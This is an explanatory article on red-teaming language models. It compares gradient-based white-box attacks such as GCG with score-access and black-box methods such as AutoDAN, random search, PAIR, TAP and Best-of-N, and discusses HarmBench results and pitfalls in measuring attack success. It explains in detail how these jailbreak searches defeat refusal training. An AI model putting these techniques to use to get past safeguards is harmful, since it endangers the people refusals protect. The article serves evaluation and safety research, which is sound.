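# White-box and black-box red-teaming of language models: what the comparisons show

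## What internal access means and why it was expected to help

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions under which a model misbehaves. With a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, testers usually look for prompts that get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping someone break into a computer network. They may also look for faults that refusal training doesn't address, such as a political slant, a tendency to flatter the user, or a backdoor (a secret phrase that switches the model to different behavior). Developers red-team their own models before release, outside evaluators test models at the developers' invitation, and academics test models whose weights anyone can download.

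A tester using a chat window can type prompts and read replies. A tester who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, can also follow the computation through every layer and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output.

Studies that compare white-box and black-box red-teaming try to measure how much a red-teamer gains from access to a model's internals. Their results are easy to misread because they always reflect both how useful that access is and how well current methods use it. When an attack that uses the internals fails, the internals may hold little information about the model's weaknesses, or the attack may have used that information poorly.

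### What a tester can see and change

Black-box access means that the tester can send inputs and see only the generated text. There are different levels of black-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count as black-box several privileges that ordinary customers lack, including reading the model's raw reasoning, switching off the safety filters around it, and querying a version that never went through harmlessness training.

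A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Score access, often called gray-box access, lets the tester see these probabilities as well as the text. Two prompts can produce identical refusals even though the model gave refusal a probability of 99% for one and 55% for the other. A tester who sees these probabilities knows that the second prompt is the better one to try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies this access as black-box, calling it "Blackbox (with logits)", where logits are the raw scores.

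Control of the prompt format is hard to place on this scale. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one stretch of text, with markers showing where the user's words stop and the model's begin. An ordinary user writes only the user's part, but a tester who controls the format can also write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this technique, called prefilling, to customers as a way to set the format of an answer. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a software framework. Prefilling doesn't require access to the internals, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can do it, so some of a white-box tester's advantage may come from control of the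 format rather than from gradients.

White-box access means the tester can read the model's weights and activations and compute gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. A gradient measures how strongly a small change in each input number would raise or lower a quantity that the tester picks, such as the probability of a particular reply.

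Internal access can include permission to change the model as well as read its internals. The tester can add something to the activations while the model runs, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples so that its weights change. Both methods can reveal abilities that refusals hide, but the tester is then examining an altered model. Classifications also differ on fine-tuning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning on the tester's own data in the gray-box tier and reserve the white-box tier for fine-tuning with a custom objective. The gray-box placement fits commercial practice, since some developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without letting them see its weights.

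The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box access most broadly, giving the attacker full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Casper and colleagues put training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Their division is more useful for judging how much gradients help, because a tester who has read the training data may find a fault without computing any gradients.

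Most third-party evaluations still typically have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that voluntary external audits of leading private models had, to public knowledge, mainly analyzed inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. Developers have reasons to limit access, since even token probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture. However, Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor could run white-box analyses without receiving the weights, because the model stays on the developer's servers.

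### How testers count success

Most of the comparisons rest on one number, the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for automated attacks, define it for a behavior y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the test cases that an attack method has produced, f(xᵢ) is the target model's reply to one of them, and c is the judge, a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. The ASR is then the share of test cases that worked.

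Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published success rates usually give the share of *goals* an attacker reached, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A prompt that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

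One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which samples many replies under varied settings, and 31% for GCG, a gradient-guided search. The sampling method drew 392 replies per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates measure different things and cannot show which method is more effective. In their own experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests without any attack, drew 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output highly random, and recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. A comparison of gradient and sampling methods therefore has to settle how many tries each method gets before its success rates are informative.

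The judge is the other weak point. It may be a person, a search for key phrases or, most often now, another language model. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share α of its attempts. The rate that the judge reports will on average be

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because its errors run in different directions on the two systems, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

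The same distortion can affect comparisons between attack methods, in favor of either white-box or black-box ones. Gradient-guided searches tend to produce strings of gibberish, which may draw confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. Methods that sample thousands of replies have thousands of chances to produce a false positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. That figure overstates how often judges err in ordinary use, because the annotators labeled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The finding still matters for ASR, which counts the flagged replies. One remedy in the study is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged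 replies that humans confirm.

### Eliciting a named behavior and discovering an unnamed fault

The formula for attack success rate (ASR) includes y, the unwanted behavior, which someone has to specify before the search begins. Most research on automated red-teaming takes this form. The tester starts with a request the model should refuse and searches for a prompt that makes it comply. Gradients suit this task well because, once the target is specified, the tester can compute the probability of a compliant reply and increase it.

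An auditor looking for unknown problems in a new model has no target output y. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that much red-teaming is of this kind, meant to find "unknown unknowns" and prove that a problem exists, not to measure how often it occurs. Gradients have no obvious use at this stage because the auditor has not yet specified a quantity to differentiate. Other parts of white-box access might help more. For example, an auditor could search the activations for concepts that should not be active in an innocent conversation, then use what they find to form a hypothesis to test. Evidence about how well gradients work for elicitation therefore applies only weakly to discovery, and results on discovery are of little use for judging gradients.

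### The precedent of image classifiers

The expectation that internals would give testers a decisive advantage came largely from computer vision. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label. In the 2010s researchers found that they could change a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make the classifier mislabel it. The method that became the standard way of finding such changes, projected gradient descent (PGD), fits on one line. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

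xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, given its weights θ and the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the answer worse. The attack moves each pixel a small step α in the direction that does. The operation Π then brings the picture back within a set distance of the original if it has moved too far, and the cycle repeats. One backward pass through the network computes the sensitivities of all the pixels at once, whereas a tester without gradients has to estimate them from many queries.

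In theory, a gradient-based search could get stuck almost anywhere, but when Mądry and colleagues started one from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also tested how much internal access helped against a network they had hardened by training it on such attacks. On a standard set of small color photographs, the network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box attacks and transfer attacks (those prepared on another model).

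According to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, broke defenses far more effectively than any human could. This is unusual in computer security, where human ingenuity finds most of the best attacks. Gradient attacks became the accepted test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combined two versions of PGD with two other attacks in a package called AutoAttack. By 2022, a public leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). One of the four attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It was included because an individual attack can fail badly on some classifiers where another works.

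There was also a logical reason to expect access to help, since whoever holds the weights can do everything a black-box tester can, and more. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a sign that something has spoiled the gradient. They examined nine published defenses and found that seven seemed strong only because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. After working around the problem, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. The logical argument holds for the best possible tester at each level of access, but not necessarily for a particular algorithm, which may ignore most of what the weights make available. The seven defenses also show that a white-box attack with a poor gradient can make a defense look much stronger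 than it is.

Researchers who turned to language models brought gradient methods with them, though it was clear early on that these methods suit text less well than images. Pixel values vary continuously, so gradient methods apply to images directly, as NIST notes, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2024 and granted that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. They still expected white-box access to work better, partly because an auditor could combine both kinds of attack.

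### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for internal access combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Casper and colleagues list several of them: white-box attacks are more efficient, withstanding them gives greater assurance, and white-box methods detect anomalous failures more reliably.

The narrowest question is whether internal access makes attacks more efficient, meaning that they succeed more often with the same resources. To test this, an experimenter must give attackers with and without access the same limit on queries to the target, generated replies or arithmetic operations. The choice of unit can determine which attacker does better, because computing a gradient takes processing time but may reduce the number of queries needed.

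A safety case needs a limit on how badly the model could behave, and internal access may give a firmer one. Failed attacks never prove that a model is safe, but they are stronger evidence when the attacker is more capable. If a tester who can rewrite the model's activations cannot elicit a behavior, a user who can only send prompts probably cannot either. Casper and colleagues give an example that involves no attack, in which an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. Limits estimated using internal access can also be too pessimistic, because a model may misbehave under manipulations that no real user could carry out.

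Internal access can be less efficient than black-box testing and still be worth having if it reveals faults that output-only testing misses. The overlap between the faults each method finds therefore matters more than the overall success rate. A method that succeeds on a tenth of its targets adds a good deal if black-box testers would never have found that tenth. Casper and colleagues think this likely for the unintelligible prompts that gradient searches produce, which neither human intuition nor a black-box search would probably find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, on the ground that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in use. A suspicious pattern in the activations is only a lead until the auditor shows that the model does something wrong.

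## How each kind of attack searches for a failure

Automated attacks on language models repeatedly propose a prompt, get information back from the target, and use it to choose the next prompt. Published algorithms differ in how much information they get each time, from hundreds of thousands of gradient values to a single yes or no, and in what they count as progress. Some raise the probability of a reply that the tester chose in advance, while others keep going until the target writes any reply that a judge accepts. The results of comparing two algorithms therefore depend on how each one defines progress, as well as on its access to the target.

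### GCG and the token-forcing loss

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the white-box method that most comparisons use. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the harmful request unchanged and add a 20-token suffix, which the algorithm rewrites until the model complies. The algorithm searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. They target this opening rather than a complete harmful answer because many different answers would do. They include the restatement because a suffix optimized only for an agreeable first word might succeed by changing the subject.

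Let x stand for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and t₁ to t_H for the tokens of the target phrase. The token-forcing loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

It falls as the phrase becomes more likely and would reach zero if the model were certain to produce it.

Tokens can't be adjusted by small amounts, so GCG takes its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each position in the suffix. This vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. The model's first operation multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each entry, even though no token is 90% one word and 10% another. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every entry at every position. If gᵥ is the slope for token v, then swapping the current token u for v should change the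 loss by roughly gᵥ − gᵤ. At any one position gᵤ is the same for all candidates, so GCG ranks them by gᵥ and keeps the 256 with the most negative values.

The ranking is approximate because a slope describes the effect of small steps, and a swap is a large one. GCG uses the ranking to shortlist 256 candidates at each of 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt and measures the true loss. It then adopts the swap with the lowest loss, the "greedy" choice in the method's name, and starts again from the new suffix. The published algorithm adopts the best of the 512 candidates even when all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

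A standard GCG run has 500 steps with 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations in total. Llama 2 and Vicuna, the open models that Zou and colleagues attacked, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Without gradients, a tester would have to check 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 swaps at every step to find the best single one. One such step would take two and a half times as many evaluations as an entire GCG run. GCG uses the gradient to narrow the 640,000 swaps to a shortlist of 5,120, or 0.8%, and then evaluates a random tenth of the shortlist.

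Zou and colleagues note that most of the computation goes into the 512 evaluations rather than the gradient. Each evaluation requires only the probability of the target phrase, which a tester with sufficiently detailed access to the model's scores could also obtain. The attack uses the gradient to choose which swaps to evaluate.

An attack's success depends heavily on how it uses the gradient. AutoPrompt, an older method, computes the same gradient as GCG and makes the same number of evaluations per step, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. In a test of making Vicuna 7B output exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. Two other white-box methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on none.

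GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests and several models at once. It sums the gradients across requests and models, and adds a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. A tester can then use the suffix in a transfer attack on a closed model, without access to its internals. In one run on four open models, transfer success rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, while the loss leveled off. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting to the open models. The loss is also an imperfect proxy for harm on the model under attack, because it depends only on the opening of the response. A model can agree to help and then refuse, or comply with a different opening from the one the loss measures.

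### Searching on probabilities without a gradient

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses a random search that doesn't need gradients. The search starts from a 25-token suffix and repeatedly changes a few neighboring tokens at a random position. It keeps a change only if it raises the probability the target gives to one agreeable word as the first token of its reply. Each try returns only that probability. The search may run for 10,000 iterations and restart up to 10 times, though one start was usually enough. Without restarts, it uses at most 10,000 evaluations, about 4% of GCG's 256,000.

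The suffix follows a long handwritten template that tells the model how to open and structure its reply. The template probably keeps the suffix from changing the subject, a problem that Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid and that aiming at one word seems to invite. Andriushchenko and colleagues built the template by adjusting its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and watching the same probability, so they were using score access by hand before the automated search began. For difficult requests, they start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, which they call self-transfer. The starting point evidently mattered as much as the search rule on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests, random search raised that to half, and self-transfer raised it to all 50.

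AutoDAN, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, introduced, keeps GCG's loss but replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm maintains a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. The first generation consists of variants of a handwritten jailbreak prompt, which GPT-4 rewords to make them differ. AutoDAN scores each prompt by the log-probability that the target gives to the agreeable opening phrase. The top 10% pass into the next generation unchanged. To fill the other places, the algorithm draws parents with probability

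P(i) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

where Sᵢ is the score of prompt i. Because the score is a log-probability, a prompt that makes the phrase twice as likely has twice the chance of becoming a parent. Pairs of parents exchange sentences half the time, and about one offspring in a hundred goes back to GPT-4 for rewording.

Between these rounds, AutoDAN changes individual words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words elsewhere in the population with higher-scoring near-synonyms. It runs five rounds of word changes for each round of sentence exchanges. The search stops after 100 iterations, or earlier if the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals. *CRaFT* (2026), a paper on locating the features behind refusal, used AutoDAN as a baseline with a population of 16 prompts, so 100 steps would score about 1,600.

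Liu and colleagues chose this design because they wanted fluent prompts, and they argue that token gradients are a poor guide to choosing words in meaningful text. The method was only slightly faster than GCG on their hardware, taking 12 minutes per request against 15. Like random search, it also relied on text written by a person. Adding the handwritten starting prompt to a plain version of the algorithm raised its success rate on Llama 2 from 27% to 42%. GCG starts from meaningless filler, so a comparison between GCG and AutoDAN reflects prior knowledge of jailbreaks as well as the value of the gradient.

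### Attacker models that read the replies

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model to write the prompts. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) give this attacker model a harmful goal and one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority, or role-play. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the exchange. If the judge doesn't rate the attempt a success, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes a new prompt along with an assessment of what to improve. The target receives each prompt without any record of earlier attempts.

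At each step, the attacker model receives up to 150 tokens of text from the target and a verdict. This is far less numerical information than a gradient provides, but a refusal often includes a reason, which a language model can respond to and a token-swapping search could not. The attacker model also uses what it learned in training about persuasion and how chatbots behave, which does not come from access to the target.

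PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) usually runs 30 separate conversations of up to three prompts each, so it makes at most 90 queries and can revise its prompt only twice per conversation. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations generally worked well, which suggests that PAIR depends more on the variety of its starting points than its name implies.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), extends this procedure. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in play. Before any reach the target, an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends if any answer scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, up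 to a limit of ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. With one variation per round and no discarding, TAP is the same as PAIR.

If the evaluator discarded nothing, these settings would allow 340 queries: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight. In practice, TAP averaged between 12 and 116 queries, depending on the target. Mehrotra and colleagues also removed TAP's two additions, branching and the off-topic filter, one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate dropped from 84% to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request to make up for its using fewer queries. Without the filter, the success rate dropped to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 23 to 55. They attribute the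 lower success rate to off-topic prompts, which can fill all ten places and push out the prompts that still ask for the right thing.

PAIR and TAP depend on a judge during the search, unlike GCG and random search. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it rarely counted a failure as a success. Measured against the majority view of three human annotators, it counted 7% of failures as successes but missed 47% of successes. A search with this judge will often discard a working prompt and keep searching, which raises its query count and lowers its success rate. Mazeika and colleagues point out that PAIR and TAP originally used the same judge to guide the search and to report the result, so prompts could end up fitted to the judge's mistakes and failures could be counted as successes. HarmBench supplies one classifier for the search and another for the final score.

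The papers on PAIR and TAP compare their few dozen queries with GCG's 256,000, but the two kinds of query involve different work. In a GCG query, the model processes a prompt and a fixed phrase in one pass and generates no text. In a PAIR query, the target generates a reply, and the attacker model and the judge also have to run. PAIR needed an average of 10 queries per success on Vicuna, so GCG used more than 25,000 times as many. The gap in time is much smaller. Chao and colleagues report 34 seconds for a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna, while Mazeika and colleagues report 20 minutes per test case for GCG on models with 7 billion parameters. By those figures GCG took about 35 times as long, though the comparison is rough because the machines and stopping rules differed. The number of queries matters to a tester who pays for a commercial service or might be noticed by its provider, while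 computing time is the more natural measure for someone who runs the model locally.

### Best-of-N: repeated tries without learning

Best-of-N makes the least use of the target's replies. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) takes a request, alters it at random by scrambling characters, changing capitalization and adding typographical noise, and sends it to the target. GPT-4o then judges whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the algorithm returns to the original request and makes a fresh set of random alterations, up to 10,000 times. The algorithm uses this yes-or-no judgment only to decide whether to stop, not to choose the next prompt.

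Best-of-N succeeds partly because it alters the request and partly because the model picks its words with some randomness. With 500 tries per request on three commercial models, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repetitions of the plain request. But when Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N thus tends to find prompts that sometimes work, whereas GCG tries to make one particular reply as likely as possible. Hughes and colleagues also checked the flagged replies by hand to remove the judge's false positives.

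Success grows with the number of tries N in a fairly regular way, which they describe with the formula

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b were 0.3, ten times as many tries would halve the left-hand side and take a success rate of 50% to about 71%. Fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

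This regularity comes from the mix of requests. If a single request has a fixed chance of success on each try, the probability that all N tries fail shrinks exponentially as N grows. Across a collection of requests, the share that has not yet succeeded can follow a slower power law, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that any finite set of requests follows the power law only until its hardest member dominates, after which the decline becomes exponential. Larger sets reach that point later, so a forecast far beyond the observed tries depends partly on how many requests the benchmark contains. Uneven sampling also complicates such estimates. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes, Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling a request once it had succeeded, so they did not collect the same number of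 tries for each.

### Attacker models that training improves

The methods described so far start again for each new request, apart from self-transfer and GCG's universal suffixes. A trained attacker carries over what it has gained in its own weights. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model π writes a prompt x, the target replies with f(x), and a judge or classifier turns the reply into a reward r. Training adjusts π to increase

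E[ r(x, f(x)) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the attacker for moving too far from π₀, the language model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a restraint like this, an attacker can stop exploring and settle on one rewarding prompt or on gibberish.

Preference learning uses comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The tester collects several prompts for the same request, marks which did better against the target, and trains the attacker to make the better prompts more likely relative to the worse ones. With either rewards or comparisons, the tester needs only the target's text if a judge supplies the reward or ranking. A tester with score access can instead base the reward or ranking on the probability the target assigns to a chosen phrase.

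Training an attacker model may take a great many queries to the target, but each new request may then need only a few. The average number of queries per request therefore depends on how many requests share the training and how widely the attacker generalizes. Mazeika and colleagues left out a reinforcement-learning attacker that Perez and colleagues published in 2022, because training it separately for every behavior would have taken more resources than they had. They did include Stochastic Few-Shot, a related method that needs fewer resources. Instead of training the attacker model, it shows the model earlier prompts as examples, choosing those that gave a target phrase the highest probability.

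Training an attack model can also hide the attack's dependence on white-box access to other models. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention work by Liao and Sun, who trained a model to generate strings like those GCG produces. A model trained on the results of a gradient search on open models can then attack a closed model through text alone.

| Method | Access to the target | Objective | Typical budget |
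|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box (gradients) | Raise the probability of a chosen opening phrase | 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations |
| AutoDAN | Score access, for a whole phrase | Raise the probability of a chosen opening phrase | Up to 100 iterations over a population of prompts |
| Random search | Score access, for the first token | Raise the probability of one agreeable word | Up to 10,000 iterations, with up to 10 restarts |
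| PAIR | Black-box | Get a reply that the judge accepts | Up to 90 queries |
| TAP | Black-box | Get a reply that the evaluator scores 10 out of 10 | Up to 340 queries; averages of 12 to 116 |
| Best-of-N | Black-box | Get any reply that the judge accepts | Up to 10,000 replies |
| Trained attackers | Black-box, or score access if the reward uses probabilities | Raise the average reward across prompts | No standard figure; heavy training, then few queries per request |

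### Why papers label AutoDAN differently

AutoDAN computes no gradients and reads no activations, yet Liu and colleagues call their setting white-box. Mehrotra and colleagues also list it among the white-box attacks, in a passage about gradient-based search. *CRaFT* calls it gray-box. Nasr and colleagues class access to token probabilities as a form of black-box access, so AutoDAN would be a black-box attack under their convention.

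The disagreement has a practical basis. Random search needs the probability of one word at the start of the reply, which some commercial services have reported. AutoDAN needs the probability of an entire phrase that the target would probably never write unprompted. Services that return probabilities only for the words they generate don't supply this, so testers mostly run AutoDAN on models they have downloaded. Mazeika and colleagues give AutoDAN results for open models and none for closed ones, as they do for the ordinary form of GCG. Their scheme has three levels of access (none, queries and parameters) and no separate level for methods that need only probabilities.

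The name AutoDAN is also confusing because three methods use it, and a reader who looks up its access requirements can easily find those of the wrong one. *ForgeDAN* (2025) distinguishes the genetic AutoDAN from a method by Zhu and colleagues, also called AutoDAN, that builds readable suffixes token by token and does require gradients. A third method, AutoDAN-Turbo, uses AI agents that accumulate jailbreak strategies over many sessions.

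Counting the genetic AutoDAN as white-box or black-box changes the tally of wins for each side. It came second to GCG in HarmBench's overall averages, so white-box methods hold the top two places only if AutoDAN is one of them. A comparison of how much gradients help should group AutoDAN with random search under score access, because both show how well an attack can do with only the target's probabilities.

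## HarmBench: the first large standardized comparison

Until 2024, researchers who proposed an attack usually tested it on their own list of harmful requests, scored it with their own judge, and compared it with only a few other methods. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups in the earlier literature and found that the comparisons rarely overlapped, which left the ranking of the attacks unclear. They built HarmBench to test many attacks the same way, and in February 2024 they published results for 18 methods and 33 models and defenses. The targets are long out of date, but the results cover a gradient-guided attack and several output-only attacks on the same 19 open models, so readers can compare the two kinds model by model.

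### Fixing the test conditions

HarmBench consists of 510 behaviors, each describing something most people would not want a public chatbot to do. Of these, 110 include images and 400 use only text. The text behaviors comprise 200 self-contained standard requests, 100 contextual requests that refer to a supplied passage, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the contextual requests so that a search engine would help little in answering them. In a small check, one of the researchers found answers on Google to about half of the requests sampled from each of two older datasets, and to none of 20 contextual requests.

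Earlier papers let target models write replies of different lengths. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the length, success rates measured by searching for stock phrases changed by up to 30%, more than any gap between the leading attacks. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens. It also uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each prompt has only one possible reply and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt.

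The judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they collected replies on which the two models disagreed and added them to the training data. The finished judge agreed with human labels on 93% of about 600 replies. It also did well on three kinds of trick case: replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs on random subjects, and harmful replies to a different request. The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer is wrong, such as a malicious program with bugs, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness, not skill. The copyright requests have a separate, stricter test, which checks whether the reply reproduces the protected text.

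### Averages that cover different models

On the text behaviors, GCG had the highest published average, 54.3%, followed by AutoDAN at 52.7%. TAP averaged 45.2% and PAIR 40.7%. Transferred TAP, which reuses prompts TAP generated against GPT-4 with GPT-4 as the judge, averaged 48.3%. Transferred GCG, which reuses suffixes optimized on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models, averaged 38.8%.

On the 19 open models where Mazeika and colleagues ran all six methods, GCG leads TAP, the best attack that works only from the target's replies, by three points. It leads transferred TAP by less than one. The gap between GCG and TAP in the averages above is nine points because GCG's average covers only those 19 models, while TAP's covers 29, eight of them closed. Some of the closed models were very hard to attack, and no method exceeded 5% on Claude 2 or Claude 2.1.

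| Method | Published average | Models in that average | Average on the 19 shared models | Average on 15 models, without Llama 2 and R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.3% | 19 | 54.3% | 61.8% |
| AutoDAN | 52.7% | 21 | 52.3% | 64.9% |
| Transferred TAP | 48.3% | 29 | 53.6% | 62.1% |
| TAP | 45.2% | 29 | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| PAIR | 40.7% | 29 | 45.7% | 52.0% |
| Transferred GCG | 38.8% | 29 | 45.5% | 53.8% |

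The last column leaves out four unusual targets. Three are the Llama 2 chat models, which their developer had trained against many rounds of human red-teaming. The fourth is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG. On the other 15 models, AutoDAN and transferred TAP both outperform GCG, which ranks first overall because of its results on the Llama 2 models.

The copyright requests also narrow the differences between overall scores. They make up a quarter of the text behaviors, and every method averaged under 10% on them, so an attack that nearly always succeeded on the other requests would still score little more than 75% overall. AutoDAN scored about that on Zephyr 7B, a model with almost no safety training, succeeding on 97.5% of standard requests, 96% of contextual ones and 9% of copyright ones.

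### Which attack wins on each model

GCG's advantage is clearest on Llama 2 7B Chat, where it succeeded on 32.5% of behaviors, while PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9.3%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, GCG reached 30.0% and the best output-only attack, PAIR, reached 15.0%. On the 70-billion version, GCG reached 37.5% and the best output-only attack, transferred TAP, reached 16.3%. Plain requests, with no attack, succeeded less than 3% of the time on each model.

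The number of models on which GCG wins depends heavily on which methods it is compared with. If AutoDAN is included, GCG has the highest success rate on 8 of the 19 models: the three Llama 2 models, Vicuna 13B, Baichuan 2 7B, two sizes of Qwen, and Koala 7B. AutoDAN wins on nine, transferred TAP on Baichuan 2 13B, and TAP on R2D2. However, AutoDAN uses the model's scores, so its wins are evidence for score access and don't show what a tester could do with replies alone.

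GCG beats every output-only method on 13 of the 19 models. It loses to at least one of them on Baichuan 2 13B, both sizes of Orca 2, SOLAR 10.7B, Starling 7B and R2D2. Three of its 13 wins, on Qwen 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B, are by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one behavior in 400. On the 200 standard requests alone, GCG beats every output-only method on 15 models. Some of the near ties in the overall figures therefore come from the copyright requests, on which no attack did well.

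Counting each model separately also overstates the independent evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates differed little between small and large models of the same family but a great deal between families. So the three Llama 2 wins are closer to one observation than to three, and the two Orca 2 losses are closer to one than to two.

Some of GCG's losses reflect the algorithm's weaknesses more than the value of white-box access. On Orca 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 46.0% of behaviors using the target's own gradients, while suffixes optimized on Llama 2 and Vicuna succeeded on 60.1%. Suffixes that worked on Orca evidently existed, but GCG failed to find them even with full access to the model. On SOLAR, the plain request succeeded 61.3% of the time and GCG 57.5%, so adding an optimized suffix made the model slightly less likely to comply.

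### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

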